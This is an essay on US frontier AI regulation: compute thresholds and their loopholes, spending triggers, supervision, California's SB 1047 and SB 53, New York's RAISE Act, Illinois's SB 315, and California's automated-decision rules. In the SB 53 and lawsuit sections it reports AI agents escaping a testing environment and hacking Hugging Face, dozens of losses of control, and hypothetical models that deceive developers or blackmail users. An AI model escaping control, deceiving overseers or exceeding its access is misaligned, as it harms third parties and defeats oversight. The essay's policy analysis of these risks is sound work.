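| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed change to the law |
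| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning: training an existing model further on selected data | Performance rises by about 2% once fine-tuning uses 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse: training a new model with the help of an older one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Expansion: enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it | 20% to 76% less training compute | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
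| Inference: using more computation each time the model runs | 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer usually cuts training compute about 100-fold | Take inference into account |

These proposals would keep the thresholds but make them harder to apply. Suppose a developer expands an older model and uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If expansion saved 20%, the same model built from scratch would have needed

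5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is below a 10^26 threshold. If expansion saved 76%, the figure would be

5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is well above it. The developer and the regulator could each defend their own number. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings.

Inference is the hardest of the four to deal with because it needs no extra training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the model tries a problem many times or reasons for longer. Neither the EU threshold nor the former US reporting rule counts computation used for inference. Extra inference costs money for every answer, so it is expensive when serving millions of customers but much less of an obstacle for someone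 who needs only a few dangerous answers.

This had already happened by the time many of the laws were under discussion. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside California's SB 1047.

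They also list questions that a law would have to answer before anyone could add up a model's training compute. One is whether to count the computation developers use to generate artificial training data with models. Another is how to count runs that fail and restart from a saved point. A model that kept learning after release would never finish training, so its total would keep rising. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be in scope in one state but not another, even if both laws set the same compute threshold.

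### Checking the figures

Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the EU, the UK and the former US rule and finds that none of them set up an independent technical way to verify the figures or check that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records would help with a developer that rents its computers from one provider. They would be less useful if the developer used several providers, and no use if it owned its data centres. Tamper-resistant counters built into chips could also record the number of operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

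Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores when the developer doesn't disclose the figure. The research group Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. An estimate like this may justify asking a developer for its records, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

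### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that probably fall below that level but might not. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number today must be considerably higher. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

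Forecasts made in 2025 suggest the higher threshold won't stay selective for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was 235, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. Using a different method, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Both forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, because they rely on a database of notable models and so miss some others.

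A regulator could keep its workload steadier by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a model could then leave the regulator's remit without becoming any safer, just because competitors had built bigger ones.

### Compute as a first screen

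Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses but say compute is only meant to be a first screen. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need many chips and buildings and a lot of electricity. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found another property of a model that works better as a proxy. Ansari, who criticizes relying on training compute, also thinks thresholds are necessary as a screen, though not sufficient.

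When a threshold is used as a first screen, it determines who must report or run tests, and the test results determine what happens next. This works well against over-inclusion. If the first duty is only to notify a regulator and share test results, the burden on the developer of a harmless model is fairly small. The approach helps much less with under-inclusion, because a model below the threshold never reaches the tests. A law that relies on a first screen therefore needs another way to cover such models. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets officials designate a model that falls below its threshold.

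### Companies that spend heavily

In the Carnegie Endowment paper that compares AI companies with insurers and banks, Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the trigger instead. They think the main purpose of a frontier AI law at this stage is to help the government and the public find out how serious the risks are. Researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Lawmakers would have to settle those questions before they could apply a law only to models with dangerous properties. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for these properties, since finding one would bring the model into scope.

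Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has both a powerful agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. The two might be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. If a law called for examining only the models above a threshold, it could miss all of these risks.

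Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because they keep changing their systems after release and have to keep defending them against new attacks. Once a drug company has made and shipped a pill, little it does later can make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve the product. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank.

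Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the number only as an illustration, and a law could count spending on compute instead. They put the number of companies at the American frontier at five to ten. Spending should also need less frequent updating than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. (The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also sorts developers by spending.)

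A law based on company spending handles internal use better than one based on release. A developer that spends enough is in scope whether or not it has released anything, so a regulator could ask what models it runs internally and what they have access to. If the spending is visible, the regulator would also know which companies to ask. It wouldn't have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, because the company could report regularly on any new capabilities it had found, and sooner if it was about to do something particularly risky.

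A company might try to escape oversight by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think this would work for long, because banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and because an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. I think they understate a more ordinary accounting problem.

A company like Google would have to decide which engineers and data centres count as part of general-purpose AI research and which belong to its search or advertising business. If the threshold were set in dollars, those choices could determine whether the company is covered.

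The objection that Ball and Ramakrishnan call "perhaps more concerning" is that, as methods improve, a small company spending far less than $1 billion may be able to build a model that helps people make biological weapons. They admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest separate rules for such firms if there are only a few, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. They also consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but they worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without international cooperation.

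Proponents of a spending trigger cite o1-mini as evidence against compute thresholds, because it shows that a small model can be very capable. The same example also shows a weakness in their proposal. A spending trigger would cover o1-mini because OpenAI made it, but it wouldn't cover a similar model from a small company. Silicon Valley Bank raises a similar problem for proposals that borrow from bank regulation, since it did its damage while it was below the size at which the strictest rules applied.

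Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a compromise in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company into scope. A law could also require both a large model and high spending, or require only one of the two. Requiring only one would cover a small company that trains one very large model, but not a small company that reaches the same capability cheaply.

After co-writing the paper, Ball joined the White House science office, and in June 2026 Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that he was becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures. OpenAI would be among the first companies covered by a spending trigger, so the proposal doesn't obviously serve his later employer, although large developers may prefer one predictable regime to many rules on models and uses.

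People who would base oversight on models and people who would base it on companies now agree more about what an inspector should examine, though this leaves open which companies to inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors look at a company's security, internal use and decision-making as well as its models, partly because a model can cause harm without being released. Anderljung, Ball, Ramakrishnan and Pistillo are all listed as authors, though that doesn't mean they endorse every claim in the paper.

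### Uses and sector regulators

Supporters of regulating uses argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The kind of mistake that doesn't matter in a birthday poem might matter in a patient's notes. Sector regulators already know their industries and often have the powers they need. The US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on AI in medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission has explained how its law on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI. Supporters add that rules on uses leave developers free to experiment.

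A rule on uses also covers systems far from the frontier. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out that the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order excluded every AI system then in operation. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects to treating size as a sign of danger when the risk depends closely on where people use the system. Critics of the word "frontier" go further and say the word draws officials' attention to disasters that may never happen and away from people whom an ordinary system has already denied a job or a benefit.

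The best argument for giving an AI oversight body a broad remit is that existing regulators don't cover every use, and each sees only its own sector. If employers, landlords and lenders all bought the same faulty screening tool, three regulators might each treat it as a minor local problem, while a body that covered all uses could trace the complaints back to one developer. It could also employ technical experts whom smaller regulators can't afford.

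It is hard to say where such a body's remit would end. AI Now compares AI with medicines. A company has to go to the regulator before it can market a drug, but AI has no single checkpoint like that. If the AI market includes every company that develops an AI system for its own use, then Walmart is an AI company. Many other businesses buy a model and adjust it, so they are partly developers and partly customers. A law could instead sort systems by risk, cover only commercial products, or give different duties to each company in the supply chain, but each option needs its own definitions. A new agency would also have to take over some of the existing agencies' work or agree with them on how to share it.

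Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, shows how far a rule on uses can reach. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of the bill, argue that a business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have read the bill more narrowly, but business owners would have had to guess whether it applied to them. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed the same basic framework.

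Rules on uses also come too late for some harms. A model might learn to deceive people during training, a thief might steal it before release, or a developer might give it access to important internal systems. None of these involves a customer, so a hospital or bank regulator has nothing to inspect. Even after release, the customer usually can't detect a fault that arose in training, and may be the person it harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that blackmails its user, in which case it would make little sense to put the duty on the user.

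Having one kind of rule doesn't remove the need for the other. Anderljung and colleagues said in 2023 that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that frontier rules should add to that work. The critics can fairly answer that legislators and officials have limited time, so a frontier law may still delay other laws. Giving both jobs to one body wouldn't necessarily help, because complaints about existing products could crowd out work to prevent disasters, much as timber sales crowded out wildlife protection at the Forest Service.

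### When officials should have discretion

Whatever the trigger, a law also has to settle how much freedom officials should have once a company is in scope. It can give them fixed rules to enforce or let them supervise, as bank examiners do. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as broad access to a company's information combined with discretion over what to do about it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. They might begin with informal advice, and later delay a release or require changes if they found something serious.

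Wills favours supervision for frontier developers. His article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve their goal, the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

Most uses of AI fail the first condition. If a lender's system discriminates against an applicant, the harm is recognisable, and a court or an existing regulator can apply a fixed rule to it. Supervising every business that uses AI would need an enormous staff, so it would probably fail the third condition too. Banks and some other firms already have supervisors, who can examine AI as part of their normal work.

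A compute threshold on its own doesn't need to meet the test, because a duty to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP involves little discretion. But a threshold can also identify which companies to supervise. Wills would forbid developers to train models above a certain amount of compute unless they accept supervision. He calls the companies with the most capable systems, measured by compute or other technical metrics, a natural starting point. Under this design, a property of the model determines which companies are in scope, but supervisors then oversee the whole company.

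Large developers come closest to meeting all three conditions. There are few of them, their methods change faster than legislators can rewrite rules, and much of what a regulator needs to know is confidential. Whether the second condition holds depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and Wills accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He also warns that supervisors may become too friendly with companies that can pay them much more, that their access to secrets makes them a target for hackers, and that their remit may expand into areas that other regulators handle better. Small firms with dangerous models meet the conditions less well, because supervision becomes impractical when there are many of them.

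The third condition is harder to accept after Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank's supervisors had the access and discretion that Wills describes, and they still acted too slowly. They had standard measures of capital and liquidity, whereas AI supervisors would have to judge a company's safety while researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

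## California, New York and Illinois: similar narrow laws, different agencies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law aimed mainly at large developers. The laws impose similar duties, requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and tell the state about serious incidents. But the states chose different agencies to run them. California sends incident reports to its emergency office, New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois leaves enforcement entirely to its attorney general. California had earlier considered creating a dedicated AI regulator but dropped the idea.

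### SB 1047 and its shrinking regulator

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and very large losses, and its first version created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and issued standards. An early text of *SB 1047* also let the Division charge fees and keep them in a separate fund, though the Legislature would have had to approve the spending.

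Amendments that summer placed the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024) lists its powers at that point, which included writing rules on open-source AI and advising the governor on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also proposed letting the Division update the definition of a "covered model" from 2027, which would have given a new agency some control over its own remit.

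In August Wiener removed the Division. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the change to concerns about "excessive institutional overhead". The amended bill gave three of the Division's duties to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board, expanded to nine members, would have overseen that work.

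So the power to move the threshold remained after the regulator that was supposed to use it was gone. That power was weaker than it looks because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*, the compute condition could take an expensive model out of scope but couldn't bring a cheap one in, given the separate cost threshold.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether the threshold for regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous.

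It's reasonable to complain that the bill covered too few models, but that is an argument for covering some small models as well, and the veto left the state with no frontier law at all. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz also rejects regulating uses instead. He argues that if developers build a system unsafely, the state can't make it safe by restricting what the developers tell people to do with it, since nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users or the system. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener.

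The veto message is harder to reconcile with Newsom's decision a year later to sign a law with the same compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One defence is that SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent catastrophes, so the public might have assumed that the state had the risk under control. The later law mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing. It misses the same small models, but fewer people are likely to assume it guarantees safety.

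### What the California Report advised

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom requested after the veto, came out in June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the report's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, none of which requires a large new agency.

Bommasani and colleagues thought training compute was the most attractive of the cost measures, but they wanted legislators to combine it with other measures for most purposes. They also wanted a way to update a metric's value and to replace the metric if it stopped working.

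Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report's recommendations in July 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

### The scope of SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is

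9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP,

so the model is now in scope, although the first run alone was not. This deals with one of the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. It does nothing about inference, which the law doesn't count.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has hardly any sales would therefore be exempt from these extra duties, however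 capable its models were. The California Report had warned of a similar problem with size tests.

The definition of catastrophic risk has three parts:

- There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm must arise from a single incident.
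- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government. The single-incident condition also excludes large losses that add up across many smaller incidents. If ten thousand people each lost $200,000 to separate AI scams, the total would be $2 billion, but each scam would fall far below the threshold.

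In California, incident reports and risk summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. The emergency office may accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, but it has no general power to write rules.

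A different agency, the Department of Technology, must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. The incident reports go to the emergency office, so unless that office uses its power to pass them on, the Department could easily recommend a threshold without the evidence that the law was supposed to produce.

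*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, defends starting this way. Singer and colleagues argue that officials know too little to write good rules yet, but that waiting could leave people exposed, so the law gets developers to produce evidence that later laws can use. But they also say that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its means of checking what developers tell it. Several of the writers have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is acquiring some expertise, and another works at Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

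### New York's office and Illinois's audits

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million in penalties for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

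The rewrite brought New York much closer to California. The two states now have the same definition of catastrophic risk and identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the rewrite also created an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) with power to adopt rules, and California has no equivalent. Developers will send their reports there, not to the Attorney General as the bill first provided (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

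Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
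| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | DFS office, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the DFS office for some duties | Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
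| Rulemaking | Only to accept federal reporting standards | Rules to implement the act | No express power |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The Illinois audits test whether a developer keeps its own safety commitments. They give the state a better check on large developers without adding new harms or companies to its remit. But a developer with modest commitments will find the audit easier to pass.

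Because no Illinois agency has express power to fill in the law's details, legislators had to settle more of them in advance. They added amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of trade secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Large developers will pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

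Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models in all three states. Congress could end that standard by overriding the state laws.

### SB 53's first year

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without applying safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). This kind of dispute is hard for the state to win, because the developer wrote the framework and can explain what it meant. No public enforcement case appears to have followed.

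A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's list of critical safety incidents explains why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the risk has materialised. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Someone could have argued that the July incident fitted this category, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

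Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, and he has a good case on this point. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That included incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Lawyers could have argued over "demonstrably", but a model breaking into another company's servers would have been hard to exclude.

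OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's definition of a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not agents that took over only the developer's own systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

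### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack and other incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* likewise describes two claims: that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other parties' systems, and that unsafe development endangers the public at large. SB 53 could still come into the argument, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, but the state hasn't made it a separate claim.

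The older laws suit Bonta's purpose better in some ways. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for money penalties against developers. The penalties he is asking for are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It would take

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

proven violations by one defendant to equal the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

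OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet. Public nuisance law can apply broadly in California, where an appeals court in 2017 applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. Still, a judge might not accept that testing software is comparable to promoting lead paint.

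The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and they aren't 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the state has had trouble getting details, even with subpoenas, about events that SB 53 may not have required anyone to report.

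Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year has gone roughly as the group expected. A watchdog made the February accusation, OpenAI itself announced the July attack, and the Attorney General then investigated. The emergency office may also have received useful reports, but outsiders can't tell because the law keeps individual reports confidential and the office's first public summary isn't due until 2027.

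### How much the choice of agency matters

An emergency office is a sensible place to send an urgent warning because it can receive a report at night and knows whom to call. But it doesn't normally inspect companies or judge their internal controls, and California's office can't widen its AI work without a new statute. This limit protects against mission creep, but it also leaves the office with no way to ask for reports on near misses, even after an incident that clearly warrants them.

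DFS has much more experience writing rules for companies. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that state officials said placing the office there built on the department's existing work. In 2015 the department used its existing powers to create a licence for virtual currency businesses, and in 2017 it issued detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. If its AI office does the same, New York's requirements could become much more detailed than California's within a few years.

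For example, the New York office could define by regulation what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company, which both states' statutes leave undefined. In California, a court or the Legislature will have to define it. The New York office could probably also specify what a risk summary must contain, which would help with the thin summaries that worry Kwon and Casper.

It couldn't lower the 50-person threshold to five, because the statute sets that number. New York's courts also limit agency rulemaking, independently of the federal decisions on *Chevron* and major questions. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's indoor smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. In 2014 the court used the same reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. Under these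 cases, a rule that explained "extensively" would be fairly safe, but a rule that extended the law to deepfakes or hiring software would not.

Experience with banks also doesn't guarantee good supervision. DFS was the state supervisor of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. In its own review of the failure, the department identified staff shortages and slow escalation. A small AI office could have the same problems while supervising a harder subject.

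Attorneys general can also use laws that weren't written for AI. California's attorney general, Bonta, already had power over deceptive business practices and public nuisances, so he could respond to the July attack without an amendment to SB 53. New York and Illinois also have general consumer protection laws that their attorneys general can use, so the narrow frontier statutes are less confining than they look. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and takes a long time, and elected attorneys general have to choose among many causes. They also don't normally have staff who can evaluate a frontier model, so Illinois's audits could be valuable if the findings reach the people deciding whether to sue.

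The agencies differ, but an agency's rulemaking power matters more than its usual subject. If California gave its emergency office the rulemaking power that New York gave DFS, and the office had the staff, its AI work could grow in much the same way. The choice of agency also made little difference to what went wrong in July. New York's law has the same categories of critical safety incident as California's, judging by the definitions in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so a similar break-in there next year would probably go unreported too, despite the 72-hour deadline. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's takes effect until January, so there is no direct evidence yet on which agency uses its powers best.

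California has meanwhile passed more AI laws. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent AI audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, the state published recommendations for further legislation that included safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Ongoing oversight would be a much larger job than collecting reports. If legislators take up the idea, they will have to decide who should do it, a question they avoided when they dropped the Frontier Model Division.

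## California's privacy agency and the dispute over its rules on automated decisions

While California's legislators argued over frontier models, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) was writing rules that covered much more ordinary AI. Voters created the agency in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24, a ballot measure that strengthened the state's privacy law and required the agency to write rules on automated decisions. After the agency published a broad draft, 18 legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce and Governor Newsom accused it of going beyond its mandate, a kind of mission creep in which an agency reads its existing law too broadly. The agency then cut the rules back.

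### What voters authorised and what the agency proposed

A single sentence in the statute directs the agency to write regulations on "access and opt-out rights" where a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology", which includes profiling. When someone asks for access, the business must give meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and the likely outcome for that person. A neighbouring clause lets the agency require risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security.

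The statute doesn't define automated decision-making technology (ADMT), so the agency had to. Its first draft, released for discussion in 2023, covered any system that processed personal information and used computation to make a decision, or even to "facilitate" a human one. That could include almost any software a manager consults. By July 2024 the agency had narrowed this to technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially" facilitates it, as CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) explains. The formal proposal of 22 November 2024 kept that wording, which would have covered a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in an important decision.

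The proposal also covered activities other than decision-making. It would have imposed duties on businesses that profiled workers, students or people in public places, profiled consumers for behavioural advertising, or used personal information to train certain systems. It also defined "artificial intelligence", a term that doesn't appear in Proposition 24.

### The objections in 2025

The fullest legal case against the draft is in a business-side letter of 19 February 2025, among the public comments released by CPPA (2025). The letter argues that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law, where it means a decision based *solely* on automated processing. It concludes that a decision a person makes with the help of software is a human decision, and that the agency had no power over it. Its example is a law firm that decides to pay a bonus to everyone who works above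 a set number of hours. A program that lists who qualifies would be "executing" a decision the partners had already made.

The letter also objects that many of the listed "significant decisions", which ranged from loans and jobs to groceries, matter socially but have little to do with privacy. The official voter guide never mentioned automated decisions or AI, so the letter argues it is implausible that voters meant to authorise rules for much of the economy. It adds that the state's Civil Rights Department was already writing rules on discrimination by automated systems.

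The legislators went further in a letter sent the same day, California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They claimed that the agency had no authority to regulate any kind of AI, under Proposition 24 or any other law, and asked it to redraft all the regulations. The letter was on the Legislature's letterhead, but only 18 of the 120 members signed it. Its lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). These facts make the letter weaker evidence of what the Legislature as a whole wanted, though they don't make its legal argument wrong.

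Newsom wrote to the board in April that the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* reports. His office had been raising its concerns with the agency's staff for a year.

The agency's defenders also relied on the ballot measure. Unions, privacy groups and civil liberties groups argued in an open letter, published by EPIC (2025), that voters had given the agency this job and that business lobbyists were trying to block it. They said many of these lobbyists told the agency to leave the subject to the Legislature while opposing the Legislature's bills on it. Jake Snow of the ACLU of Northern California told KQED that AI rules are part of privacy law because they concern people's control over how others use information about them. Consumer Reports (2025)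 also pointed to the agency's general power to adopt rules that "further the purposes" of the privacy law.

### The narrower rules

On 1 May 2025 the board voted unanimously to put a much narrower text out for comment. It adopted the rules on 24 July, again unanimously, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes each change.

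| | Proposal of November 2024 | Final rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology covered | Executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Software advises a human, who decides | Covered if the output is a primary factor | Not covered if the human's involvement passes a three-part test |
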